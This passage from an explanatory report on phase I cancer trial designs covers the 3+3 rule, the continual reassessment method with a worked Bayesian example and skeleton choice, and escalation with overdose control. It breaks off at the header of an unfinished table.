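The rule's main strength is that when it errs, it usually chooses a dose that is too low. Patients approach the MTD from below, one level at a time, and the rule usually stops escalation at a dose that is much too toxic. Rubinstein and Simon, drawing on simulations over many curves, estimate an 85 to 90 percent chance that the chosen dose has a DLT rate between roughly 10 and 45 percent. This is good protection against a disastrous choice, but the range includes doses that most oncologists would call too weak and others they would call too toxic.

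How well the rule protects patients also depends on the spacing of the doses. In the ladder with toxicity rates of 5, 10, 33 and 60 percent, the last step nearly doubles the toxicity, and about a tenth of patients receive the top dose. When toxicity rises slowly near the target, the rule's caution can leave patients on lower doses than they could tolerate. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander tried the version of the rule that can return to a lower dose on six doses with rates of 6, 15, 29, 31, 33 and 35 percent. The top four were all tolerable by the usual standard, but 62 percent of patients received one of the lowest two doses.

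## The continual reassessment method

In *Continual reassessment method* (1990), O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed a design that, unlike the 3+3 rule, sets a target toxicity rate and uses the results from every dose. After each patient or cohort, statisticians fit a dose-toxicity curve to all the data so far. The next patients receive the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target.

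O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher argued that the shape of the whole curve matters little in a phase I trial because doctors only need to find one dose on it, so a very simple curve will do if it is roughly right near the target rate. They also had an ethical aim, which O'Quigley and Conaway put in statistical terms in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (2010). Each patient should receive the dose that the investigators would have named as the MTD had the trial ended just before that patient joined.

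### The steps

1. Choose the target toxicity rate θ.
2. Guess the DLT probability at each dose. Statisticians call this list of guesses the skeleton and write s₁, s₂ and so on for its values.
3. Choose a curve with one adjustable number, a. In the power model, the DLT probability at dose i is pᵢ = sᵢᵃ, with a greater than zero.
4. Choose a prior, which is a set of weights showing how plausible each value of a seems before the trial.
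5. Treat a patient or a cohort, count the DLTs and update the weights.
6. Use the new weights to estimate the DLT rate at every dose, and give the next patients the dose whose estimate is closest to θ.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the trial reaches its planned size or meets a stopping rule. The MTD is the dose that the next patient would have received.

If a is 1, the curve is the same as the skeleton. Because the skeleton values lie between 0 and 1, a value of a below 1 raises the DLT probability at every dose and a value above 1 lowers it, which means the drug is safer than the investigators guessed.

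The update in step 5 uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results for a given value of a. If nᵢ patients have received dose i and yᵢ of them have had a DLT, then

likelihood(a) = the product, over all doses i, of pᵢ^yᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(nᵢ − yᵢ).

Statisticians multiply the prior weight of each value of a by its likelihood, then divide by the sum of these products so that the new weights add up to 1. These new weights are called the posterior. The estimated DLT rate at dose i is the average of sᵢᵃ over all values of a, weighted by the posterior.

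### A worked example

Suppose a trial tests four doses of a drug, and the target DLT rate is 25 percent. The investigators guess DLT rates of 5, 12, 25 and 40 percent, so they expect level 3 to be the MTD. To keep the arithmetic short, this example allows a to be only 0.5, 1 or 2, each with a prior weight of one third. In a real trial a can be any positive number, and a computer does the averaging.

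| Dose level | DLT rate if a = 0.5 | DLT rate if a = 1 (the skeleton) | DLT rate if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 35% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 4 | 63% | 40% | 16% |

With equal weights, the average at level 3 is 27 percent, which is the closest to the target. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher would have started there, but many investigators prefer to start lower. Wheeler and colleagues describe the Viola trial of a leukaemia treatment, in which the team started one level below its guess for the MTD. Suppose the team in our example does the same, and none of three patients at level 2 has a DLT.

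The chance of that result is (1 − p)³, which is 0.28 if a is 0.5, 0.68 if a is 1 and 0.96 if a is 2. Dividing each by their sum gives rounded weights of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.50. The estimated DLT rate is now 19 percent at level 3 and 31 percent at level 4. Level 3 is slightly closer to the target, so the next three patients receive it.

None of them has a DLT either. The chances of this second result are 0.125, 0.42 and 0.82. Multiplying them by the chances for the first cohort gives 0.035, 0.287 and 0.789, which add up to 1.111. The weights are therefore 0.03, 0.26 and 0.71, and the estimates are

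level 3: 0.03 × 0.50 + 0.26 × 0.25 + 0.71 × 0.0625 = 0.12

level 4: 0.03 × 0.63 + 0.26 × 0.40 + 0.71 × 0.16 = 0.24.

Level 4 is now much closer to 25 percent, so the team moves up. The table shows the next two cohorts, the first of which goes badly.

| Latest result | Weights for a = 0.5, 1, 2 | Estimate at level 2 | Estimate at level 3 | Estimate at level 4 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
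| 0 of 3 DLTs at level 2 | 0.15, 0.36, 0.50 | 10% | 19% | 31% | Level 3 |
| 0 of 3 DLTs at level 3 | 0.03, 0.26, 0.71 | 5% | 12% | 24% | Level 4 |
| 2 of 3 DLTs at level 4 | 0.10, 0.56, 0.34 | 11% | 21% | 34% | Level 3 |
| 0 of 3 DLTs at level 3 | 0.02, 0.44, 0.53 | 7% | 16% | 28% | Level 4 |

A team using 3+3 would have treated the same patients at the same doses up to this point, then named level 3 as the MTD and stopped. With the continual reassessment method, six patients without a DLT at level 3 partly offset the bad result at level 4, and the team returns to level 4. Wheeler and colleagues also describe a more cautious rule, under which investigators choose the dose closest to the target but not above it. A team using that rule would stay at level 3.

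In the 1990 version, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher saved computing time by averaging a and putting the result into the power model, instead of averaging the curves. After the first cohort in this example, the average a is 1.43, which gives 14 percent at level 3 and 27 percent at level 4, so the trial would have gone straight from level 2 to level 4. O'Quigley and Conaway average the curves, since computing time is now much less of a concern.

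### Where the speed comes from

In the example, the estimated DLT rate at level 4 fell from 40 to 24 percent before anyone had received that dose, based only on results from six patients at lower doses. A single number sets the height of the whole curve, so good results at one dose lower the estimates at every dose.

Results from as few as two patients can therefore change the recommended dose. Wages and Petroni (2018), in *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*, give an example with five doses and a target DLT rate of 25 percent. After two patients at the lowest dose had no DLT, level 3 had the estimated DLT rate closest to the target, at 21 percent. After two more patients had no DLT at level 2, level 4 had the closest estimate. Their program does not allow a trial to skip untested doses, so the trial would move to level 2 and then level 3 instead.

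The method carries a risk because its estimate for an untried dose depends on the assumed curve. Suppose that in the worked example level 4 causes DLTs in 60 percent of patients, although level 3 is safe. None of the three curves allows for that. The only one with a rate near 60 percent at level 4 also has a rate of 50 percent at level 3, and the six good results have almost ruled it out. The team would discover the jump in toxicity only by treating patients at level 4. The rule for choosing the dose adds to the risk because it treats an estimate above the target as no worse than one equally far below it. Escalation with overdose control changes this rule.

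The method also assumes that doctors can detect toxicity quickly compared with the rate at which patients join, according to *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* (2026). Many newer cancer drugs cause side effects weeks or months after treatment starts. Investigators can wait to observe these effects, which lengthens the trial, or choose the next dose without that information, which may expose patients to too much toxicity.

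### Choosing the skeleton and the prior

Clinicians can base the skeleton on earlier studies and their own experience, but it does not have to be an accurate forecast. Raising every value in a skeleton to the same power produces the same family of curves, so in the power model the relative spacing of the values matters more than their size. (The prior on a has to change to match.)

Wages and Petroni give two examples of bad spacing. With a skeleton of 12, 20, 21, 22 and 36 percent, the estimates for the three middle doses are always almost the same, which makes them hard to tell apart. A skeleton of 1, 20, 85, 90 and 95 percent has too wide a gap between levels 2 and 3. With a target of 20 percent, it favours level 2 so heavily that the exponent a would have to reach about 10 before the estimate at level 3 fell to the target.

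To avoid such problems, statisticians often use a method by Lee and Cheung that calculates the spacing from the range of true DLT rates clinicians would accept at the chosen dose, such as 20 to 30 percent for a target of 25 percent. Wages and Petroni's program uses a range of five percentage points on either side of the target, which gives a skeleton of 8, 16, 25, 35 and 46 percent in their example.

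The method seems to tolerate considerable error in a reasonable skeleton. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016), in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, applied it with six skeletons to data from a completed trial of the cancer drug AZD3514, and all six identified the correct MTD. That is only one trial, and James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models*, still described the guidance on choosing a skeleton as limited.

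A very wide prior can mislead investigators who want a neutral one, because it puts most of its weight on extreme curves, for which the MTD is either the lowest or the highest dose. The statistical plan for *TRAFIC*, a trial in rheumatoid arthritis, instead sets the width of the prior so that each of the trial's five doses is about equally likely to be the MTD before the trial starts.

### One parameter or two

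A curve with one adjustable number cannot match every possible dose-toxicity relationship. Some statisticians add a second, as in the two-parameter logistic model:

p = exp(b + ax) / (1 + exp(b + ax)).

Here *x* is a label for the dose, *b* sets the height of the curve, and *a* sets its steepness. Wheeler and colleagues say that a two-parameter model describes the whole curve better but is less efficient for finding the MTD. Investigators using a one-parameter model usually escalate faster, at a higher risk of DLTs.

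O'Quigley and Conaway object to the second parameter because the trial cannot supply the data to estimate it. The method is meant to settle on one dose. Once almost all new patients receive that dose, their results show only its DLT rate, and infinitely many combinations of a and b fit a single rate. A prior can hide the problem at first, but the estimates may become erratic as more patients join and the prior loses influence. O'Quigley and Conaway show that investigators can estimate both parameters if they randomly assign patients to the doses just above and just below the target, but this means deliberately treating some patients at a dose whose estimated DLT rate is above the target.

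Wages and Petroni cite simulations by Paoletti and Kramar, who generated 5,000 dose-toxicity curves and found that the one-parameter power model performed better than the two-parameter logistic model.

A hypothetical trial in Chen, Mozgunov and colleagues (2026), *Using Joint Models in Phase I Dose‐Finding Designs in Oncology*, shows how badly a two-parameter model can perform when data are scarce. The trial has five doses, a target toxicity rate of 30 percent and room for 60 patients. None of the first three patients has a DLT at level 1, but one of the next three does at level 2. Chen and colleagues fit a two-parameter curve to these six results without a prior. The best fit is extremely steep, with almost no toxicity at level 1 and near-certain toxicity from level 3 upwards. The trial therefore stays at level 2 until it ends.

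Fitting the one-parameter power model to the same six patients, with the skeleton Chen and colleagues used, gives estimates of about 19 percent at level 2 and 29 percent at level 3, so the trial would move up. As remedies, Chen and colleagues suggest using a one-parameter curve or collecting more data before fitting the curve.

### Starting without a prior

The version in the worked example is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior and updates it. Investigators who do not want to choose a prior can use maximum likelihood, which picks the value of a that makes the observed results most probable. This does not work at the start of a trial because, as long as no one has had a DLT, a larger a always fits better and the estimated DLT rate falls towards zero at every dose.

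Statisticians therefore split the trial into two stages. In the first, investigators follow a simple escalation rule until at least one patient has had a DLT and at least one has not, and in the second they fit the curve. O'Quigley and Conaway note that the first-stage results can be seen as a prior made of real data, so the two versions are more similar than they appear.

An example from O'Quigley and Shen has six doses, a target of 20 percent and a skeleton of 4, 7, 20, 35, 55 and 70 percent. None of three patients had a DLT at level 1 or at level 2, but two of three did at level 3. The best-fitting value of a was 0.715, which means that the drug was more toxic than the skeleton implied. The estimates were 15 percent at level 2 and 32 percent at level 3, so the next patient received level 2. The remaining patients also received level 2, and after 16 patients the estimate at that level was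 21 percent, close to the true rate of 22 percent. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from 7 to 39 percent.

Investigators used a two-stage design in a trial of rViscumin, a drug for solid tumours. In the first stage they treated one patient per dose, starting at 10 ng/kg, 1 percent of the MTD in dogs. The first ten patients, at doses up to 3,200 ng/kg, had no DLTs. The eleventh, at 4,000 ng/kg, had severe fatigue, which counted as a DLT and started the second stage. Much later the safety committee decided that the fatigue should not have counted, because it had gone away the same day, and the statisticians corrected the record and recalculated the curve. According to Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues (2020), in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, the trial would have ended without this correction with a lower MTD than the 5,600 ng/kg it chose after 37 patients. Wheeler and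 colleagues calculate that a 3+3 trial would have treated at least 36 patients below that dose.

### A trial in advanced leukaemia

*A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine* (Lévy, Zohar and colleagues, 2006) shows how far the one-parameter Bayesian version can jump between doses. The trial tested daily doses of 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg per square metre of body surface, with a target of 33 percent. The investigators based the skeleton of 5, 10, 15, 33 and 50 percent partly on Chinese experience with the natural form of the drug. They used the logistic model above with b fixed at 3, so only a could change.

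| Cohort of three | Dose (mg) | Patients with a DLT | Estimate at 5 mg afterwards | Estimate at 6 mg afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5% | 11% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 39% | 55% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 38% | 54% |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 27% | 45% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 29% | 46% |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 36% | 53% |

After three patients at the lowest dose, the method recommended the highest, 6 mg, which was twelve times larger. The investigators refused and chose 3 mg. One of the three patients given that dose developed very high blood sugar and fell into a coma, and the estimated risk of toxicity at 6 mg rose from 11 to 55 percent. The 11 percent came from the shortcut of averaging the model's parameter, a. Averaging the curves with the same prior gives about 29 percent, which would still have made 6 mg the recommended dose. The prior was an exponential distribution, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher thought satisfactory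 for simple trials with no more than six doses. O'Quigley and Conaway warn that it can produce alarming results in more complicated trials.

Lévy and colleagues stopped after 18 patients because three more would probably have changed the estimate at 5 mg by less than 5 percent. They named 5 mg as the MTD, with an estimated DLT rate of 36 percent and a 95 percent credible interval (the range that contains the true rate with 95 percent probability, given the model) of 16 to 59 percent. Four of the 12 patients at that dose had DLTs, including a life-threatening lung infection. Two of the 12, including the patient with the lung infection, went into complete remission, and a third patient's leukaemia returned to an earlier, chronic phase. No one at a lower dose responded as well.

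Wheeler and colleagues estimate that under 3+3 nine patients would have received doses below 5 mg, compared with six in the actual trial, and that no more than six would have received 5 mg. Their count of nine assumes three patients at each lower dose, but the DLT at 3 mg would have required three more at that dose, for a total of twelve. The first six patients at 5 mg had one DLT, so under 3+3 the next three would have received 6 mg.

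## Limits added to the continual reassessment method, and what happens when its curve is wrong

The 1990 version of the continual reassessment method starts patients at the dose the investigators believe is the MTD and can raise the dose by several levels at once. Both features depend on the skeleton being roughly right. In the earlier worked example, the team guessed DLT rates of 5, 12, 25 and 40 percent, so the first patients would receive level 3. Suppose the true rates are 22, 35, 50 and 63 percent, which makes level 1 the MTD. If three patients receive level 3, the chance that at least one has a DLT is 88 percent, compared with 53 percent at level 1.

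### The overshoot criticism

Korn, Midthune and colleagues (1994) argued in *A comparison of two phase I trial designs* that earlier comparisons had not tested the designs as investigators would use them in practice. In their simulations, the continual reassessment method treated more patients at very high doses than the standard design and took longer to finish.

The extra time comes mostly from treating one patient at a time. If doctors watch each patient for four weeks before choosing the next dose, 24 patients take 96 weeks. In cohorts of three, they take 32 weeks, not counting recruitment.

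O'Quigley (1999), in *Another look at two phase I clinical trial designs*, replied that Korn and colleagues had simulated only three dose-toxicity curves and had relied on false assumptions. Three curves are too few to judge the method in general, because its performance depends on how well the skeleton matches each one. But large early jumps are a real danger, as in the leukaemia trial by Lévy and colleagues, where the method recommended the highest of five doses after three patients had tolerated the lowest.

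Most investigators who use the method now add limits to it. Statisticians proposed many of these limits soon after the criticism appeared. They included Faries in 1994 and, in 1995, both Møller and the team of Goodman, Zahurak and Piantadosi.

### Starting low and skipping no dose

According to Jaki and colleagues, investigators usually start at the lowest dose, whatever the skeleton suggests. This protects the first patients if the skeleton is too optimistic, and lets the team find out early if even the lowest dose is too toxic. The Viola trial, for example, would have stopped if there was more than a 72 percent chance that the DLT rate at the lowest dose was at least 10 percentage points above the target.

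The drawback is that some patients receive weak doses when the guess was right. In the worked example, a team that starts at level 1 and moves up one level at a time treats six patients, in two cohorts, at lower doses before anyone receives level 3.

A rule against skipping untried doses matters most in the first few cohorts. In Wages and Petroni's example, the method favoured level 3 after just two patients had been treated at the lowest dose without a DLT. Under the rule, the next cohort receives level 2, so the team gets some toxicity data there before going higher.

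The rule limits the number of levels in a step but not the increase in dose. In the trial by Lévy and colleagues, a single permitted step from 1 to 3 mg would still have tripled the dose. The protection the rule gives depends on the dose spacing the investigators chose beforehand.

### Cohorts and coherence

Goodman, Zahurak and Piantadosi proposed treating more than one patient at each dose, which addresses the complaint about trial length. Wheeler and colleagues recommend cohorts of one to three patients, with a cohort size no larger than the planned number of patients divided by the number of doses. With larger cohorts, more patients receive a dose before anyone knows how the first of them reacted, and investigators have fewer chances to change the dose.

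Faries added a rule against raising the dose for the next patient after a DLT. Cheung (2010), in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, calls the general principle coherence. A coherent design never raises the dose immediately after a DLT and never lowers it immediately after a patient without one.

When investigators treat patients in cohorts, they compare the share of the latest cohort that had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) with the target share. They may not raise the dose if the share is at or above the target, and they may not lower it if the share is at or below the target. With three patients in the cohort and a target of 25 percent, one DLT rules out an increase.

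Statisticians have proved that the one-stage Bayesian version is coherent when investigators follow its recommendations, but overriding a recommendation can break this property. In a trial by Lévy and colleagues with a 33 percent target, one of the three patients at 3 mg had a DLT, yet the next cohort received 5 mg. The DLT lowered the recommendation, which had been 6 mg, but because the investigators had given 3 mg instead, 5 mg was still an increase.

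A slow first stage can cause the same problem. Suppose the team uses the same skeleton of 5, 12, 25 and 40 percent and treats six patients per level, one after another, until the first DLT, which occurs in the sixth patient at level 2. The investigators can now fit the curve by maximum likelihood. The best-fitting exponent is about 1.05, which gives estimated DLT rates of 11 percent at level 2 and 23 percent at level 3. The next patient would therefore receive a higher dose straight after a DLT, because the slow first stage had already built up 11 patients without one.

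Investigators can forbid such moves, although Cheung advises them to check that the ban is compatible with the rest of the design. They can also examine every possible sequence of results before the trial. For 20 patients treated one at a time, 524,288 sequences could affect a dose, though for some designs a proof shows that only about as many sequences as there are patients need to be examined.

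Coherence is an ethical rule, and Cheung points out that the most efficient way to estimate a dose-response curve, for instance in laboratory tests, may include incoherent dose changes.

### A rule-based first stage

Møller was the first to add a rule-based first stage to the continual reassessment method, adapting an idea Storer had proposed for simpler designs. This stage lets investigators put off relying on the assumed curve until they have some evidence about where toxicity begins.

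O'Quigley and Conaway describe a trial that used side effects milder than a DLT to decide how quickly to raise the dose. Investigators graded each patient's side effects from 0 (no toxicity) to 4 (a DLT) and treated one patient per dose while they saw only grades 0 and 1. After a grade 2 side effect, they treated at least one more patient at the same dose. If later patients had little toxicity, the trial sped up again, so one unusually sensitive patient could not slow it permanently.

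The choice of first stage seems to have little effect on the method's performance, provided it is reasonable (O'Quigley and Conaway). However, a very cautious first stage gives more patients weak doses and can produce the incoherent jump described above.

Even with these limits, the method treats an estimated toxicity rate above the target as no worse than one equally far below it. *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule* (Mozgunov and Jaki, 2019) argues that choosing the dose with the closest estimate ignores both the uncertainty in the estimates and the harm of treating many patients at overly toxic doses. It proposes a different criterion, with one extra parameter that sets the balance between finding the MTD accurately and avoiding toxicity.

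### Why a wrong curve can still lead to the right dose

A one-parameter curve will almost never fit the true DLT rate at every dose, but for any single dose, some value of the exponent a makes the curve match the true rate there. If a trial keeps treating patients at one dose, the results pull the estimate of a towards that value. The trial then stays at that dose unless the fitted curve puts another dose's DLT rate closer to the target.

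Suppose the team testing the invented drug from the start of the report, with a target of 25 percent, uses the skeleton of 8, 16, 25, 35 and 46 percent that Wages and Petroni's program produces. This skeleton wrongly puts the MTD at 33 mg.

| Dose | Skeleton | True DLT rate | Exponent that matches the true rate | Dose closest to the target on that curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 8% | 3% | 1.39 | 50 mg |
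| 20 mg | 16% | 8% | 1.38 | 50 mg |
| 33 mg | 25% | 15% | 1.37 | 50 mg |
| 50 mg (the MTD) | 35% | 25% | 1.32 | 50 mg |
| 70 mg | 46% | 45% | 1.03 | 33 mg |

After enough patients have been treated at 33 mg, the estimate there is close to 15 percent and the fitted curve gives 24 percent at 50 mg, so the trial moves up. A trial at 50 mg stays there, while one at 70 mg moves down to 33 mg based on the curve and then returns to 50 mg.

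Oron, Azriel and Hoff (2009), in *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs*, say that each dose "nominates" the dose in the last column of such a table. Shen and O'Quigley proved in 1996 that the maximum likelihood version of the method eventually settles on the MTD if every dose nominates it. Let Rᵢ be the true DLT rate at dose i, and let aᵢ be the exponent that makes sᵢ^aᵢ equal to Rᵢ. If dose m is the MTD, the condition is

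|s_m^aᵢ − θ| < |s_j^aᵢ − θ| for every dose i and every dose j other than m.

The proof also assumes that true DLT rates rise with dose, that the curve rises with dose and moves smoothly in one direction as the parameter a changes, that a has a finite range, and that the equation for the best-fitting a meets a technical condition. These assumptions are easy to accept for most drugs. The condition on nominations is much harder to meet, and the invented drug fails it because 70 mg nominates 33 mg.

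In 2002, Cheung and Chappell suggested a weaker condition. When the curve is fitted to the true toxicity rate at the MTD, it must recommend the MTD. When it is fitted at a lower dose, it must recommend a dose higher than that one, and when it is fitted at a higher dose, it must recommend a lower one. The trial then moves towards the MTD from either side, as with the invented drug. Oron and colleagues noted in 2009 that nobody had proved this condition is enough. *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions* (2024) also calls the original condition restrictive and adopts the weaker one as its consistency condition.

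To see how often the conditions hold, Oron and colleagues generated 2,500 random dose-toxicity curves for five doses and another 2,500 for ten. They used a target toxicity rate of 30 percent and skeletons like those common in real trials.

| Condition met | Five doses | Ten doses |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and O'Quigley's | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Only the weaker condition | 25% | 44% |
| Neither | 73% | 55% |

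The consequences for patients are less serious than these figures suggest. With five doses, the most common failure was that a trial could settle on more than one dose, which happened with 56 percent of the curves. In about four-fifths of those cases, at least two doses had true DLT rates between 20 and 40 percent, so a trial that settled on the wrong one might still have chosen a dose close to the target. The results also depend on the skeleton, and Oron and colleagues tried only one for each number of doses.

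### What 20 to 40 patients can show

Proofs of this kind apply to a trial that adds patients indefinitely. Real phase I trials usually have 20 to 40 patients, spread over several doses, and the error in an estimated DLT rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. With 12 patients at a dose whose true rate is 25 percent, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a rate of 25 percent from one of 15 percent.

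Oron and colleagues argue that using all earlier results can be a weakness in trials of this size. If the first few patients react unusually, their results affect every later estimate. The trial then treats more patients at the wrong dose, which slows the correction further. Up-and-down designs use only the latest results, so they recover faster, but they keep moving among two to four doses instead of settling on one.

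The choice of prior can also outweigh the data from a small trial. In a 2019 conference abstract, *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, Hinsley simulated trials with three doses and at most 18 patients, using three priors and six sets of true DLT rates. With one of the priors and cohorts of three, the method found the right dose in 10 to 81 percent of trials, depending on the true rates, compared with 30 to 63 percent for 3+3. Hinsley concluded that the continual reassessment method had no advantage with so few doses, because its accuracy relied heavily on a prior close to the truth.

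### How a skeleton can trap a trial

One skeleton that Oron and colleagues used has guesses of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, each double the one before. If the target is 30 percent and the true DLT rates are 10 percent at level 4 and 30 percent at level 5, then level 5 is the MTD.

After many results at level 4, the fitted curve estimates 10 percent toxicity there and 57 percent at level 5. Level 4 is closer to the target, so the trial stays there, at a third of the intended toxicity. Treating more patients at level 4 only confirms the 10 percent estimate. A run of good early results might instead move the trial to level 5, where it would also stay, so the dose the investigators recommend depends on chance.

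The trap comes from the large gap between 40 and 80 percent in the skeleton. The trial moves from one level to the next when the estimated DLT rates at the two levels are equally far from the target. With this skeleton, that distance is 5 percentage points between levels 1 and 2 but 23 points between levels 4 and 5. The trial can therefore settle at level 4 if that level's true DLT rate is anywhere from 7 to 40 percent.

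Methods that assume no curve can also fail. Jaki and colleagues prefer them when investigators have no good reason to assume a particular curve, because they assume only that toxicity does not fall as the dose rises. Cheung gives an example using the simplest kind. The target DLT rate is 20 percent and patients join in pairs. Neither patient at level 1 has a DLT, but one of the two at level 2 does. The estimate at level 2 is now 50 percent, and no number of good results at level 1 can lower it, so the trial never returns to level 2. If level 2 is the MTD, with a true rate of 20 percent, this happens at least 36 percent of the time.

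An assumed curve avoids this problem because good results at level 1 also lower the estimated risk of toxicity at level 2. Cheung found a similar problem in a Bayesian curve-free design and suggested an informative prior to restore some of the link between doses.

### Setting the gaps from an indifference interval

Lee and Cheung's method for choosing a skeleton makes the gaps equal in the sense that matters for moving between doses. Statisticians call the range of true DLT rates that clinicians would accept, from θ − δ to θ + δ, the indifference interval, and δ is its half-width. They choose the skeleton so that, whenever two neighbouring doses are equally far from the target, their estimates are exactly θ − δ and θ + δ. For the power model, this gives

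log sᵢ₊₁ = log sᵢ × log(θ + δ) / log(θ − δ).

With a target of 30 percent, a half-width of 5 points and level 3 as the guessed MTD, the skeleton for levels 1 to 5 is 12, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. If the true rate at level 4 is 10 percent, the fitted curve gives 17 percent at level 5. That is closer to the target than level 4's 10 percent, so the trial moves up.

If a long trial settles on a dose between the lowest and highest, that dose's true rate must lie within the interval. More than one dose may qualify. In Cheung's example, with a target of 20 percent and a half-width of 6 points, the trial may end at either of two neighbouring doses on a shallow curve, but only the MTD lies within the interval on a steep one.

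A narrower interval is not always better, because it puts the skeleton values closer together, which slows escalation according to Wheeler and colleagues. Cheung adds that the interval is a large-sample property, so a small δ does not guarantee good results in a small trial.

### Averaging over several skeletons

Investigators who cannot agree on one skeleton can use several and combine them by Bayesian model averaging, as Yin and Yuan proposed in 2009. Each skeleton starts with a weight, often the same for all. After each cohort, statisticians multiply each skeleton's weight by the probability of the observed results under that skeleton, averaged over the prior for a, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The estimated DLT rate at a dose is the weighted average of the skeletons' estimates.

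In the earlier worked example, the model estimated a 28 percent DLT risk at level 4 after four cohorts, and the trial returned to that level even though two of the three patients treated there had had a DLT. If the team had also included a skeleton of 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent, to allow for a sudden rise in toxicity at the top dose, the four cohorts would have received the same doses. But their results are 5.7 times as probable under the second skeleton, so its weight would have risen from 50 to 85 percent. The averaged estimates would have been 8 percent at level 3 and 45 percent at level 4, and the trial would have stayed at level 3 for the next patients.

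This is the safer decision if level 4 harms most patients, but if its true toxicity rate is 25 percent, the second skeleton keeps patients away from the correct dose for longer. Averaging also cannot help much if none of the skeletons resembles the true curve near the MTD.

A similar approach helps in trials of drug combinations. When investigators don't know which of two combinations is more toxic, they list several possible orders of toxicity and use the results to favour one. *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* explains that even an endless trial is not guaranteed to settle on the right combination unless at least one listed order puts that combination in its correct place.

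### Testing the design before the first patient

Wheeler and colleagues recommend simulating many trials before the real one begins. The simulations should cover cases where each dose in turn is the MTD, where every dose is too toxic and where every dose is too weak. Wheeler and colleagues also suggest including unlikely but extreme cases, such as several doses far below the MTD followed by one far above it. For the Matchpoint trial, which had four doses and a target DLT rate of 40 percent, statisticians simulated six sets of true rates, including two in which the target fell between doses.

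Average results over thousands of simulated trials can hide an alarming decision in one of them, so statisticians also list dose transition pathways, which show the dose the method would recommend after every possible result in the next few cohorts. With cohorts of three, each cohort can have zero to three DLTs, so three cohorts give 64 pathways. Doctors can review them and ask for changes, as the Viola team did.

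The trial's statistician told Wheeler and colleagues that Lévy and colleagues chose their prior only after extensive simulations. The first entry in a list of pathways would have shown the jump to the highest dose.

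## Escalation with overdose control

In the worked example, the continual reassessment method moved the trial up to level 4 because the estimated DLT rate there, 24 percent, was the closest to the target of 25 percent. That estimate is an average over three possible curves, and on two of them level 4 is too toxic. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed escalation with overdose control in 1998 to account for this uncertainty. Statisticians keep a probability distribution for the MTD and update it after each patient. The next patient receives the highest dose whose probability of exceeding the MTD is at most α, a limit called the feasibility bound. Investigators choose α separately from the target toxicity rate, and it is often 0.25.

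### From a prior to a dose

*Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) explains how EWOC uses the two-parameter logistic curve. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks expressed the curve in terms of the MTD and the DLT rate at the lowest dose, because doctors can have an opinion about both. A team without strong opinions treats every MTD in the planned dose range as equally likely, and does the same for every DLT rate between zero and the target at the lowest dose. The first patient receives the lowest dose, and Tighiouart and Rogatko recommend stopping the trial if that patient has a DLT.

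Babb, Rogatko and Zacks used the method to find the MTD of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil, given with two other drugs. The doses ran from 140 to 425 mg per square metre, the target toxicity rate was one third and the bound was 0.25. If the first patient has no DLT at 140 mg, the team learns only about the DLT rate at that dose, not where in the range the MTD lies, so the second patient receives the dose a quarter of the way up the range, 211 mg.

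Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, simulated a 40-patient trial with these settings and a true MTD of 300 mg. After 211 mg, the next five patients received 243, 261, 276, 290 and 300 mg, so the steps became smaller even though no patient had yet had a DLT. The first DLT came in the eleventh patient, at 336 mg. Nine of the first 17 patients received more than the true MTD, and after 17 DLTs, the last patient received only 214 mg. The bound limits the risk of overdose given what the team knows at the time, and the team knows little early in a trial.

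### How the cost of an overdose fixes the bound

The bound follows from a judgment about how much worse it is to give a patient too much than too little. Let x be the dose. The loss for one patient is

α × (MTD − x) if the dose is below the MTD,

(1 − α) × (x − MTD) if the dose is above it.

Now let F(x) be the probability, given the results so far, that the MTD is below x. Suppose the team raises the dose by one small unit. With probability F(x) the patient was already above the MTD, and the extra unit adds 1 − α to the loss. With probability 1 − F(x) the patient was still below it, and the extra unit saves α. The expected loss therefore changes by

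(1 − α) × F(x) − α × (1 − F(x)) = F(x) − α.

The expected loss falls as the dose rises until F(x) reaches α. The method chooses that dose because it minimizes the expected loss.

The loss from a unit of overdose is (1 − α)/α times the loss from a unit of underdose. If investigators want this ratio to be r, they have to set the bound α to 1/(1 + r).

| Cost of a unit of overdose, compared with a unit of underdose | Feasibility bound |
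|---|---|
| The same | 0.50 |
| 2 times | 0.33 |
| 3 times | 0.25 |
| 4 times | 0.20 |
| 9 times | 0.10 |

A team that uses the common bound of 0.25 therefore treats an overdose of 10 mg as three times as bad as an underdose of 10 mg.

### The worked example again

In the worked example, the chance that a dose exceeds the MTD is the sum of the weights of the curves on which its toxicity is above the target. Level 4 is above the target on the curves with a equal to 0.5 and 1. Level 3 is above it only on the curve with a equal to 0.5, and is exactly at the target on the curve with a equal to 1.

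| Results so far | Chance that level 3 is too toxic | Chance that level 4 is too toxic | Next dose, continual reassessment | Next dose, bound of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
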